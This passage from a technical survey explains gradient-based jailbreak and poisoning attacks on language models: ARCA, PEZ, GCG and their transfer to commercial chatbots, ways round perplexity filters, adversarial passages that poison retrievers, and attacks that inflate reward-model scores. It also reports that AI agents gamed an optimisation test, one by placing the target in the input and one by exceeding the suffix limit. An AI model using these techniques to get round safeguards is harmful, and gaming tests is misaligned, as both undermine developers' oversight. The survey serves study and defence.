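The first term does not involve $v$. The second measures how well $v$ follows "rain", and one forward pass gives its exact value for every word in the vocabulary. The third would need a separate forward pass for each $v$, because $v$ is part of the input, so ARCA uses a linear estimate instead. A gradient with respect to the embedding of $v$ covers only the third term. Ranking by that gradient alone would favour words that lead well to "likely" even if they could never follow "rain", and the gradient would be zero for the last word of the output. ARCA adds the exact and estimated parts, ranks all the words by the total, and computes the true objective for the best few.

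For its linear estimate, ARCA also computes the gradient at several random words in the position and uses the mean. In the two-dimensional example with a curved loss, the gradient at "good" predicted a rise of 1.6 for "film" and 0.6 for "fine", when the true changes were −0.4 and 0.48. The average of the gradients at all three words is (0.45, 0.58), which predicts 0.27 for "film" and 0.52 for "fine". The prediction for "film" is still wrong, but "fine" now correctly ranks above "film". If the output is fixed and only the prompt changes, every term of $\log p(o \mid x)$ needs an estimate, and this averaging is the main difference between ARCA and AutoPrompt.

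Jones and colleagues audited a GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. They report that ARCA found more examples of each target behaviour than AutoPrompt or GBDA, including hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities. They also report that many of the prompts had similar effects on GPT-3. ARCA did much worse on chat models.

Optimizing this kind of objective finds whatever scores highly, which may not be a fault in the model. One of the paper's examples of a factual error is GPT-2 completing "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott". Scott held that office until January 2019, so the answer was probably correct when the training data was collected.

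### Gradients at real tokens

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, returned to projection. Their method, PEZ, keeps a continuous vector for each prompt token and repeats three operations:

1. Project each vector $P$ to the nearest token embedding, $P'$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $P'$, so that the model only ever receives real tokens.
3. Apply that gradient to the continuous vector: $P \leftarrow P - \gamma\, \nabla_{P'} L$, where $\gamma$ sets the size of the step.

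As in T-PGD, small steps add up until the vector is nearer to a different word, and from then on the gradient is computed at that word. The idea comes from training neural networks with binary weights, where researchers had found that keeping a continuous copy of the weights works better than rounding them after every step.

PEZ needs one forward and one backward pass per step, whereas AutoPrompt runs the model on every shortlisted candidate. PEZ therefore uses less computation per step, but it doesn't check that a new token lowers the loss. In its tests, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) ran PEZ for 3,000 steps and kept the best prompt from the whole run.

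Wen and colleagues tested PEZ mainly on images. CLIP is a model that maps pictures and texts into a shared space, and the loss was one minus the cosine similarity between a picture and the prompt. They gave the finished prompt to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and measured how closely the new picture resembled the original. They compared PEZ with CLIP Interrogator, a tool that combines an automatic caption with phrases from a large bank, and with a soft prompt, which consists of optimised vectors that nobody has converted to tokens:

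| Prompt | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

The column headings name four image collections. PEZ nearly matches CLIP Interrogator, which uses almost ten times as many tokens, and clearly beats it when both use the same number. CLIP Interrogator's largest lead is on Lexica.art, where most of the phrases in the images' original prompts are also in CLIP Interrogator's phrase bank.

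The soft prompt scored well below PEZ on all four collections, although it could take any value and the generator uses the same text encoder as CLIP. Restricting the search to real tokens weakens an attack on the target model, but here it helped the prompt transfer to another model. Similarly, longer PEZ prompts always fitted CLIP better, but the generated pictures stopped improving beyond about 16 tokens.

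## Why earlier attacks failed on chat models, and what greedy coordinate search changed

ARCA and GBDA succeeded in their designers' own tests, but they mostly failed when Carlini and colleagues tried them on a chat model in 2023. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini's group also ran the attacks on problems known to have solutions, and they failed on most of those too. Later that year, a small change to AutoPrompt produced an attack that worked on a model of the same family.

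### Text that the attacker cannot change

When Jones and colleagues audited models with ARCA, the search could change everything up to the point where the model began to generate. This makes the task easier, because the last few words of a prompt strongly affect the next one. An attacker who wants the model to output "York" can end the prompt with "New". A chat application puts the user's message inside a template instead. If the attacker controls the text $X$, the model receives

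$$P_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{\text{post}},$$

where $\|$ joins pieces of text. $P_{\text{pre}}$ holds the earlier conversation, and $P_{\text{post}}$ always includes a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The attacker's tokens have to control the reply from the other side of that fixed text.

Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and allowed each attack to add up to 30 tokens. The goal was a toxic phrase of one to three tokens, and an attack succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. The added tokens went either before the user's question or after it. The success rates were:

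| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after it | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna is a version of LLaMA further trained on conversations, which also taught it to avoid toxic replies. The other two models had no such safety training.

ARCA's success seems to depend on both the distance between its tokens and the reply and the model's training. On LLaMA, putting the question between the tokens and the reply cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. When the tokens came after the question, ARCA did far worse on Vicuna than on LLaMA, which suggests that Vicuna's extra training made it harder to attack.

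The comparison with earlier work is less clear. In Jones's tests, ARCA made GPT-2 produce toxic text less than 40% of the time, even with full control of the prompt. Carlini and colleagues cite this result and expect the chat markers to lower the rate, yet they report 84% for GPT-2 in their own tests. The tests must differ in other ways, perhaps in the number of tokens allowed or the definition of success, so comparisons within the table are safer.

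The definition of success was generous and included a few cases in which Vicuna output the phrase followed by a statement that it was joking or that the phrase was inappropriate.

### Problems with known solutions

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have succeeded on a vulnerable model. To test whether attacks meet this condition, Carlini and colleagues built test problems on GPT-2 by brute force. They took a piece of Wikipedia text, put up to a million different token sequences in front of it, and recorded what GPT-2 generated next.

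GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. Carlini and colleagues chose rare continuations like this closing bracket as targets, each with a probability of about one in a million over the sequences they tried. The attack then had to find a sequence that produced the target. The targets were harmless, and every problem had at least one solution.

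They also gave the attacks more tokens than the known solution needed:

| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by construction because it was used to find the test problems. It is still a useful comparison because random guessing would beat both attacks with enough computing time. If one sequence in a million works, for example, a million random guesses have about a 63% chance of including a solution.

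The low scores mean that the earlier failures on Vicuna say very little about Vicuna. Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a working attack text exists, and that ARCA finds such texts 11.1% of the time. After ARCA fails, the chance that one exists is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.889}{0.5 \times 0.889 + 0.5} \approx 0.47 .$$

The failure lowers the estimate by only 3 percentage points. The true detection rate on Vicuna could differ, but Carlini and colleagues expected a chat model to be harder to attack than GPT-2, which would make a failure even less informative.

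The test shows that the attacks were weak, but not that Vicuna was vulnerable. To show vulnerability, Carlini and colleagues attacked models that accept images as well as text. These models convert a picture into vectors and feed them to a language model alongside the token embeddings, so an attacker can optimise the pixels by ordinary gradient descent. The image attacks succeeded every time on all the models tested, including one built on Vicuna.

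Some vectors in the embedding space can therefore produce the unwanted output even if no sequence of real tokens matches them. He and Glass had found the same gap in their dialogue models. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that a better text attack would succeed.

### Searching every position at once

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) supplied that attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both papers. The method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), builds on AutoPrompt, which in turn builds on HotFlip.

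Take the weather assistant from the previous section, with the same target reply, "rain is likely", and the same loss. The attacker adds six tokens after the user's question. With small numbers chosen for illustration, one step of GCG works as follows:

1. Run one backward pass to get the derivative of the loss for every vocabulary token at each of the six positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 100 tokens with the most negative derivatives, which are the ones that the linear estimate favours.
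3. Draw 100 single-token swaps at random from the 600 on the six shortlists.
4. Run the model on each of the 100 altered texts, keep the one with the lowest true loss, and repeat from there.

HotFlip chooses swaps by the gradient's ranking, while GCG uses that ranking only to decide which swaps to test. The published GCG algorithm then keeps the best of the new texts, even if all of them are worse than the current one, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

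Like GCG, AutoPrompt shortlists tokens by gradient and checks them with the true loss. GCG changes only how positions are chosen. AutoPrompt picks one position before each step and tests all its candidates there, whereas GCG spreads the same number of tests across all positions.

This matters if the useful swaps cluster at a few positions. Suppose 20 of the 600 shortlisted swaps would lower the loss, all at the fourth position. AutoPrompt makes progress only if it picks that position, which happens one time in six. GCG's 100 random draws miss all 20 about 3% of the time ($(580/600)^{100}$), so it makes progress about 97% of the time. If only one of the 600 swaps were useful, both methods would find it about one time in six. Su and colleagues' comparison of shortlists for search systems fits this account.

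Zou and colleagues also changed the target. For most purposes, they aimed for a reply that opens by agreeing to the user's request, rather than for one exact reply, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

### How much better the search was

To compare optimisers, Zou and colleagues used AdvBench, a benchmark that they built from 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. The harder task was to make the model output a given string exactly. The strings averaged 16 tokens. The easier task was to make it attempt to follow an instruction that it would normally refuse. On 100 examples of each, the success rates in 2023 were:

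| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact string | Vicuna-7B, instruction | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

AutoPrompt and GCG used the same loss and checked the same number of candidates per step, so the way each chose which position to change probably explains the gap between AutoPrompt's 25% and GCG's 88%. This difference mattered much less on instructions, where many different replies could count as a success. On that task, AutoPrompt came within 4 percentage points of GCG on Vicuna.

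The zeros for PEZ and GBDA are harder to interpret because the compute budgets differed. GCG and AutoPrompt each ran about 256,000 forward passes per target. PEZ and GBDA ran 16 searches in parallel for the same number of steps, or about 8,000 passes if each search needed one per step. They might have done better with an equal budget, but their losses were so high that a modest increase would probably not have been enough. The average loss on Vicuna was 2.3 for PEZ and 2.9 for GBDA, compared with 0.1 for GCG. If these are averages per token, a typical target token had a probability of about 6% under GBDA and about 90% under GCG.

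GCG can also optimise one suffix for many instructions by adding up their gradients and losses, much as the trigger search did for film reviews. Zou and colleagues trained a suffix on 25 instructions and tried it on 100 others. On Vicuna, GCG and AutoPrompt both succeeded on 98% of the new instructions, but on Llama-2 GCG succeeded on 84% and AutoPrompt on 35%.

Oddly, GCG's shared suffix worked better on Llama-2 than suffixes optimized for a single instruction, which succeeded only 56% of the time. A search for a single instruction may find a suffix that produces only the agreeable opening. This is less likely when the suffix has to work on 25 instructions.

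### The transfer claims of 2023

The result that drew most attention was that suffixes built on small open models also worked on commercial ones. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another open chat model, and tried them on 388 instructions. These figures describe systems that their developers have long since replaced:

| Model in 2023 | No suffix | Best of three short suffixes | At least one of four suffixes works |
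|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column gives the paper's headline results, though the paper's overview lists slightly different figures of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. A success in the column could come from any of four suffixes, and for PaLM 2 also from any of eight sampled replies, so the column overstates how well any one suffix transferred. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies.

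They also found that transfer improved and then declined during a long search, while the loss on the source models kept falling. The later steps seem to have overfitted to those models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They used the same combinations of source models as Zou's group, optimised three suffixes for each combination, and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful replies. They judged the replies with a classifier called Llama Guard, which is more reliable than looking for stock refusal phrases, as earlier work had often done.

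Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. On Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. Meade and colleagues counted any decrease as zero, so none of the suffixes raised the rate on these models. The test even favoured the attack, because it reused the instructions the suffixes were optimised on.

Developers had trained all the resistant models on judgements about which of two replies is better, using reinforcement learning from human feedback or a related method. Vicuna, Guanaco and the other easy targets had only learned to imitate example replies. Imitation taught some of these models to refuse plain requests, and one of them gave harmful replies to only 2.1% of requests across five benchmarks, but they remained vulnerable to optimised suffixes. Much of GCG's reputation therefore comes from attacks on Vicuna, a model in the more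 vulnerable group.

Preference training didn't make a model immune, since Zou's group had succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But Meade and colleagues found that even direct attacks on such models were unreliable. Three suffixes optimised on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Of three suffixes optimised on the 7B and 13B versions together, two had no effect on either model.

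The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues argue that most GCG runs fail to find a transferable suffix, not that no such suffix exists. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues reported the success rate of the best of a few suffixes, or the combined success rate of several, and neither figure shows how often a run fails.

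Newer measurements also suggest that transfer depends mainly on the target model. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, optimised tokens on each of five open models and tried them on the other four. Success rates were 52% to 73% on Vicuna, but at most 5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 1% on Llama-2-7B.

The rates of 31% to 59% reported for Mistral-7B may not reflect transfer at all, because no rate without an attack was given for comparison. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) found that a Mistral-7B model complied with 52% of a different set of harmful requests without any attack.

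### Perplexity filters

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that accepts a prompt of $n$ tokens only if

$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) < T .$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity under the chat model. The threshold $T$ is the highest value for any unaltered AdvBench instruction, chosen so that all of those instructions pass. A second version divides the prompt into windows of ten tokens and rejects it if any window's log-perplexity exceeds a threshold set in the same way.

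Windows help because a short suffix can have little effect on the average over a long prompt. Suppose ordinary text has an average negative log-probability of 2.3 per token, and random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 average about 10.4. Then 20 random tokens after 20 ordinary ones give an average of 6.3. After 180 ordinary tokens, the average is only 3.1, but a window that falls inside the suffix still averages 10.4.

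Without a filter, GCG's suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna, 70% to Falcon and 96% to Guanaco. The windowed filter caught every altered prompt on all five models tested, and the simple version missed only 1% on one of them.

The filter also rejected some harmless prompts. On instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the simple version rejected an average of 6% and the windowed version 9%. For Guanaco, the windowed version rejected 16%. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high for blocking prompts outright, and suggest passing suspicious prompts to a further check.

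An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss, as GBDA does against classifiers, but this worked badly with GCG. As the weight on perplexity increased, the success rate soon fell to about that of a plain request with no suffix. At the highest weight at which the attack still worked, only about 20% of the altered prompts passed the windowed filter.

In images, an optimiser can usually satisfy two such goals together because it can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts. A suffix has only a few tokens, and each has to serve both goals. By Jain's estimate, GCG also uses 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical image attack, so searching for longer requires a lot more computation.

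Perplexity filters still detect the gibberish produced by the gradient-based optimisers in use in 2023, but they offer much less protection against fluent attacks. In tests by Turbal and colleagues on four open models, a perplexity filter reduced the success of GCG and GBDA to zero. Without the filter, GCG had succeeded on 69% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B and 77% to Mistral-7B. They also report that an attack kept its success rate under the filter when its candidate tokens came from a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides.

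### What happens when one part changes

Later work has replaced individual parts of GCG, which helps show what each part contributes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the gradient with a prediction of it. A linear formula, fitted in advance for a particular model, computes this prediction from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass, so the attack needs no backward pass. The attack uses the predicted gradient to shortlist swaps, but still selects among them using the true loss.

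HarmBench and JailbreakBench are two sets of harmful requests for testing chat models. The success rates, with random suffixes for comparison, were:

| Model and benchmark | Random suffix | GCG, computed gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
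| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error. The version with predicted gradients produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second. On Qwen3-4B, a newer model, both versions succeeded on at most 5% of HarmBench requests and on no JailbreakBench requests.

The predicted gradients were not especially accurate. Ciosek and colleagues also attacked embeddings directly, taking ten gradient steps without checking candidate tokens. On Qwen2.5-3B, this attack succeeded 72.1% of the time with computed gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. GCG can use similarly rough predictions without a measurable loss because checking the candidates corrects many of the errors.

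This raises the question of whether GCG needs a gradient at all. Ciosek and colleagues used random suffixes without searching for better ones, so their results don't settle it. The missing comparison is between GCG and a version that draws its candidates at random but still keeps the one with the lowest true loss.

Turbal and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 25% of requests against the full-precision Llama-3-8B, but on none when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. They suspect that compression makes the gradients less accurate. If GCG can work with predicted gradients, as the result above suggests, less accurate gradients may not be the whole reason. The sample was also small, at 48 requests.

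The position of the adversarial tokens had made a big difference to ARCA on LLaMA. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised tokens to go either before or after the request, using 100 AdvBench instructions, and found that neither position was consistently better. On Qwen2.5-7B, tokens before the request succeeded on 60% of instructions and tokens after it on 45%, but on Mistral-7B the rates were 71% and 94%.

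They then tried each set of tokens in both positions and counted a success if either worked. For tokens optimised to go first, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. The largest gain was in transfer from Llama-2 to Vicuna, from 24% to 73%. Testing only one position can therefore understate a model's vulnerability. Some of the gain may come from having two attempts, but the paper doesn't check this by trying two different suffixes in the same position.

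The most ambitious change was to automate the design of the optimiser. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents started from a library of 33 published methods, then wrote, tested and revised new attack algorithms. In the main test, the optimiser could choose 15 input tokens to make the model produce a harmless sequence of ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a method can succeed only by optimising well. A solution should also exist, because 15 tokens have room for the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them. The test therefore shares the main advantage of Carlini's brute-force problems.

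On targets the agent had not seen, the best algorithm written by Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average loss of 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest published method reached 4.02, or 2.45 after an automatic search for better settings. In a different task, against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text, the best new algorithms made the model output a chosen harmless word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method.

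Agents can also exploit the test. One based on GPT-5.5 started the search with the target already in the input, which gave a very low loss without a better optimiser. The researchers excluded that version from the main comparison. In another run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and searched for lucky random seeds. These changes lowered the loss on the training example but did not help on new ones.

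Most of the genuine progress came from combining published methods and tuning their settings. The new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. Claude's best training loss was 2.12 when it began with GCG alone and 0.12 when it began with the full library.

The best algorithm from the random-token test built on ADC, not GCG. ADC is a 2024 method that optimises weighted mixtures of tokens and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. It is related to GBDA, which had failed on every exact string in Zou's comparison. GBDA's failure in 2023 was evidence against that version of relaxation, with the budget it had, but not against relaxation in general.

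## Attacks on current classifiers, retrieval systems and reward models

Many classifiers and scoring models are now large language models with a different output layer. They still return a label or a number, so the same token searches apply, and it is easier to tell whether an attack has worked than with generated text. Recent experiments have targeted classifiers, retrievers that find passages for a search query, and reward models that score a chain of reasoning.

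### Classifiers of different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger classifiers are harder to fool. They started from two families of open models, Pythia (2023) and Qwen2.5 (2024), and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that scores two labels. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers between 0.5 and 14 billion. Each classifier learned one task from 20,000 examples:

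- Spam: decide whether an email is spam.
- IMDB: decide whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful and Harmless: decide which of two chatbot conversations has the more helpful, or more harmless, replies.
- PasswordMatch: decide whether two passwords are the same.
- WordLength: decide which of two words is longer.

The main attack was GCG, which added ten tokens, $s$, to the end of each text $x$. Against a chat model, GCG's loss covers a target reply. Here it is the cross-entropy for the wrong label $\bar y$:

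$$\min_{s}\ -\log p(\bar y \mid x \,\|\, s).$$

Howe and colleagues ran a separate search for each text and counted only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly beforehand. In PasswordMatch and WordLength, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore anything after the second password or word, so the extra tokens cannot change the correct label. For the other tasks, they checked a random sample by hand.

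Larger classifiers were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia classifier on almost every text and the largest on fewer than 20%. On Spam, a Pythia classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on WordLength size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam.

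These success rates come from very short searches, which Howe and colleagues chose so that the results would not all be near 0% or 100%. On IMDB and Spam, GCG ran for ten steps and tested 1,280 candidates, about a two-hundredth of the number in Zou's comparison of optimisers. The 20% for the largest classifier therefore doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed with a longer search. On Helpful and Harmless, GCG ran for only two steps. No classifier reached 75% accuracy on those tasks even before the attack, so many of the correct answers were probably near the decision boundary.

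More computation helped the attacker much more reliably than size helped the defender. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's computation, the results roughly follow a straight line on suitable axes:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b .$$

The odds of success therefore grow in proportion to $\kappa^a$. If, for illustration, $a = 0.5$, then a hundred times as much computation multiplies the odds by ten, which raises a success rate of 2% to 17%, or one of 50% to 91%.

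Each attack step takes more computation against a larger model, so Howe and colleagues express the computation used in an attack as a fraction of that used in pretraining. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token for a forward pass and $4N$ for a backward pass, while pretraining on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$. $N$ therefore cancels in the fraction, and because all the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, a given number of attack steps is the same fraction at every size. Attacking larger classifiers usually took a larger fraction, though not for every task and attack.

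### Training compute against attack compute

Howe and colleagues also trained the classifiers on attacked texts. In each round, they ran GCG on 200 training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. They lengthened the attack from 8 steps to 64 as training went on. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total.

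The protection carried over to BEAST, a black-box attack that builds a suffix one token at a time, but it depended heavily on where in the text the attack tokens appeared. When GCG placed its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, training on suffixes gave no reliable protection at any model size, although Howe and colleagues ran that test only once.

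To compare the two sides, they estimated how much computation $A$ the attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent $C$ on adversarial training. The trend lines have the form

$$A \propto C^{\,s},$$

with $s$ below 1 at every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation would make the attack only 1.41 times as expensive, so an attacker who also doubled would gain ground. But larger models make the attack more expensive for a given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, sufficiently large models could eventually cost more to attack than to defend.

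That is an extrapolation from tests that used the same attack the defender trained on. The slope was even worse for the defender against unfamiliar attacks. The two budgets also cover different things. The defender spends $C$ once per model, while the attacker spends $A$ on every text and, at a 2% success rate, would need about 50 texts for one success. A slope below 1 shows which side gains when both budgets double, but it doesn't show which side spends more.

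Classifiers also serve as content filters, so these trends bear on safety systems as well as on spam and film reviews.

### Passages that match many queries

A dense retriever converts a query $q$ and every passage $p$ in a collection into vectors. It returns the passages most similar to the query, usually measured by the dot product $E_q(q)^\top E_p(p)$, where $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the query and passage encoders. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang et al., 2023) attacks such systems by adding passages to the collection. The attacker doesn't have to change the model or anyone's query, so the method suits sites such as Wikipedia or Reddit, where the public can add text.

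The attacker collects a set $Q$ of typical queries and looks for the passage $a$ with the highest average similarity to them:

$$\max_a\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q)^\top E_p(a).$$

Zhong and colleagues start from a real passage and use the version of HotFlip that changes one random position at a time, computing the true similarity for each replacement on a shortlist. To make several passages, they group similar queries and optimise one passage for each group. The resulting passages are gibberish, but they don't need to keep the original meaning, only to be irrelevant to the queries that retrieve them.

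They tested five retrievers on Natural Questions, which has about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. An attack succeeds on a query if at least one added passage appears in the top 20 results. The test queries played no part in the search. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* later repeated the experiment with the original code and with a faster version:

| Retriever | 1 passage (2023) | 10 passages (2023) | 50 passages (2023) | 50 passages, repeated (2025) | 50 passages, faster version (2025) |
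|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 24.4% | 31.5% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 34.5% | 43.4% |

The original Contriever, which was trained without labelled question-passage pairs, is by far the easiest target. Zhong and colleagues used 500 adversarial passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, to fool all five retrievers on at least half of the queries.

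For the fine-tuned Contriever, the repeated experiment gave a rate of 48.4% with one passage, where Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.5%. The 2025 researchers suspect a typing error in the original table, but one such error can't explain the whole discrepancy, because their rates for this retriever were higher in every setting. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, they got 95.3% instead of 34.9%.

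The faster version cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes by using a property of the dot product:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q)^\top E_p(a) = \bar q^{\,\top} E_p(a), \qquad \bar q = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q).$$

The attacker can average the queries once and then compute one gradient instead of one per query. Both methods give the same gradient for the same queries. With a single passage, however, the faster version's results varied much more between runs. The 2025 researchers attribute this partly to its use of a single gradient, but because the gradients are identical, the cause must be elsewhere in the implementation or in the random starting passages.

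### Why some retrievers are so easy to fool

The dot product rewards long vectors as well as similar directions:

$$E_q(q)^\top E_p(a) = \|E_q(q)\|\,\|E_p(a)\| \cos\theta .$$

On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* found that ordinary passages had an average vector length of 1.69 under Contriever, while adversarial ones averaged 8.51. At these lengths, if a relevant passage has a cosine of 0.8 with the query and an adversarial one has 0.2, they score 1.35 and 1.70, leaving out the query's length, which is the same for both. The adversarial passage ranks higher even though its direction is much less similar to the query's, and it can do so for many unrelated queries. Under Dragon+, a more robust retriever, adversarial vectors were only 8% longer than ordinary ones.

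This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two retrievers, and the researchers did not score the same passages by cosine similarity alone, which would remove the advantage of length. It does fit another of their results. They optimised passages towards the average of other passages in the collection, without using any queries, and still fooled both versions of Contriever on more than 80% of queries. The added passages amounted to 0.01% of the collection, which is about one passage for ArguAna's 8,674.

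A long vector would also help a passage in subjects it was not optimised for. Zhong and colleagues took 50 passages optimised on Natural Questions and put them into other collections. Contriever retrieved them for 94.1% of questions about finance and 69.6% of ArguAna's queries. But the passages hardly ever worked on another retriever. The success rate was below 0.5% between the two versions of Contriever and zero between different families, and success rates in the 2025 experiments were also mostly zero. The attack never succeeded against BM25, an older method that matches words instead of vectors, even when Zhong and colleagues optimised passages for it directly.

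An attacker usually wants the passage to carry a message. Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy claim at the start of the passage and optimised only the remaining tokens. The attack's success rate on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

### Retrievers built from large language models

The retrievers above use BERT-style encoders. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer retrievers built from generative language models. These resisted white-box poisoning better than the older encoders, and larger retrievers in the Qwen3 family tended to be more robust than smaller ones. Passages built to attack one retriever were again largely ineffective against others.

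A retriever that resists one attack better can still be vulnerable to others. *TROPT* (2026), which introduces a common framework for text optimisers, tested a narrower attack with a newer optimiser. Ten attack passages in the MS MARCO collection reached the top results for 72% to 76% of queries about Harry Potter on the two models tested. Where a model's gradients were unavailable, the attack used random search. These rates are not comparable with those for general questions, because ten passages can more easily match a narrow range of queries. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested a different attack on eight embedding models and also found that stronger models gave no protection.

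The findings are compatible if newer retrievers resist HotFlip's search for broadly similar passages but not a stronger search aimed at one topic. Running both optimisers on the same retrievers and queries would test this directly.

### Raising the reward of flawed reasoning

A reward model scores a language model's output, often so that reinforcement learning can train the language model to score higher. A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens that raise the reward of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

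Their search optimises a weighted mixture of tokens at each position, using Gumbel-softmax as GBDA does. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau) \in B} R(q, \tau \oplus e) - \lambda\,\Omega, \qquad \Omega = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{v} p_{i,v} \log p_{i,v}.$$

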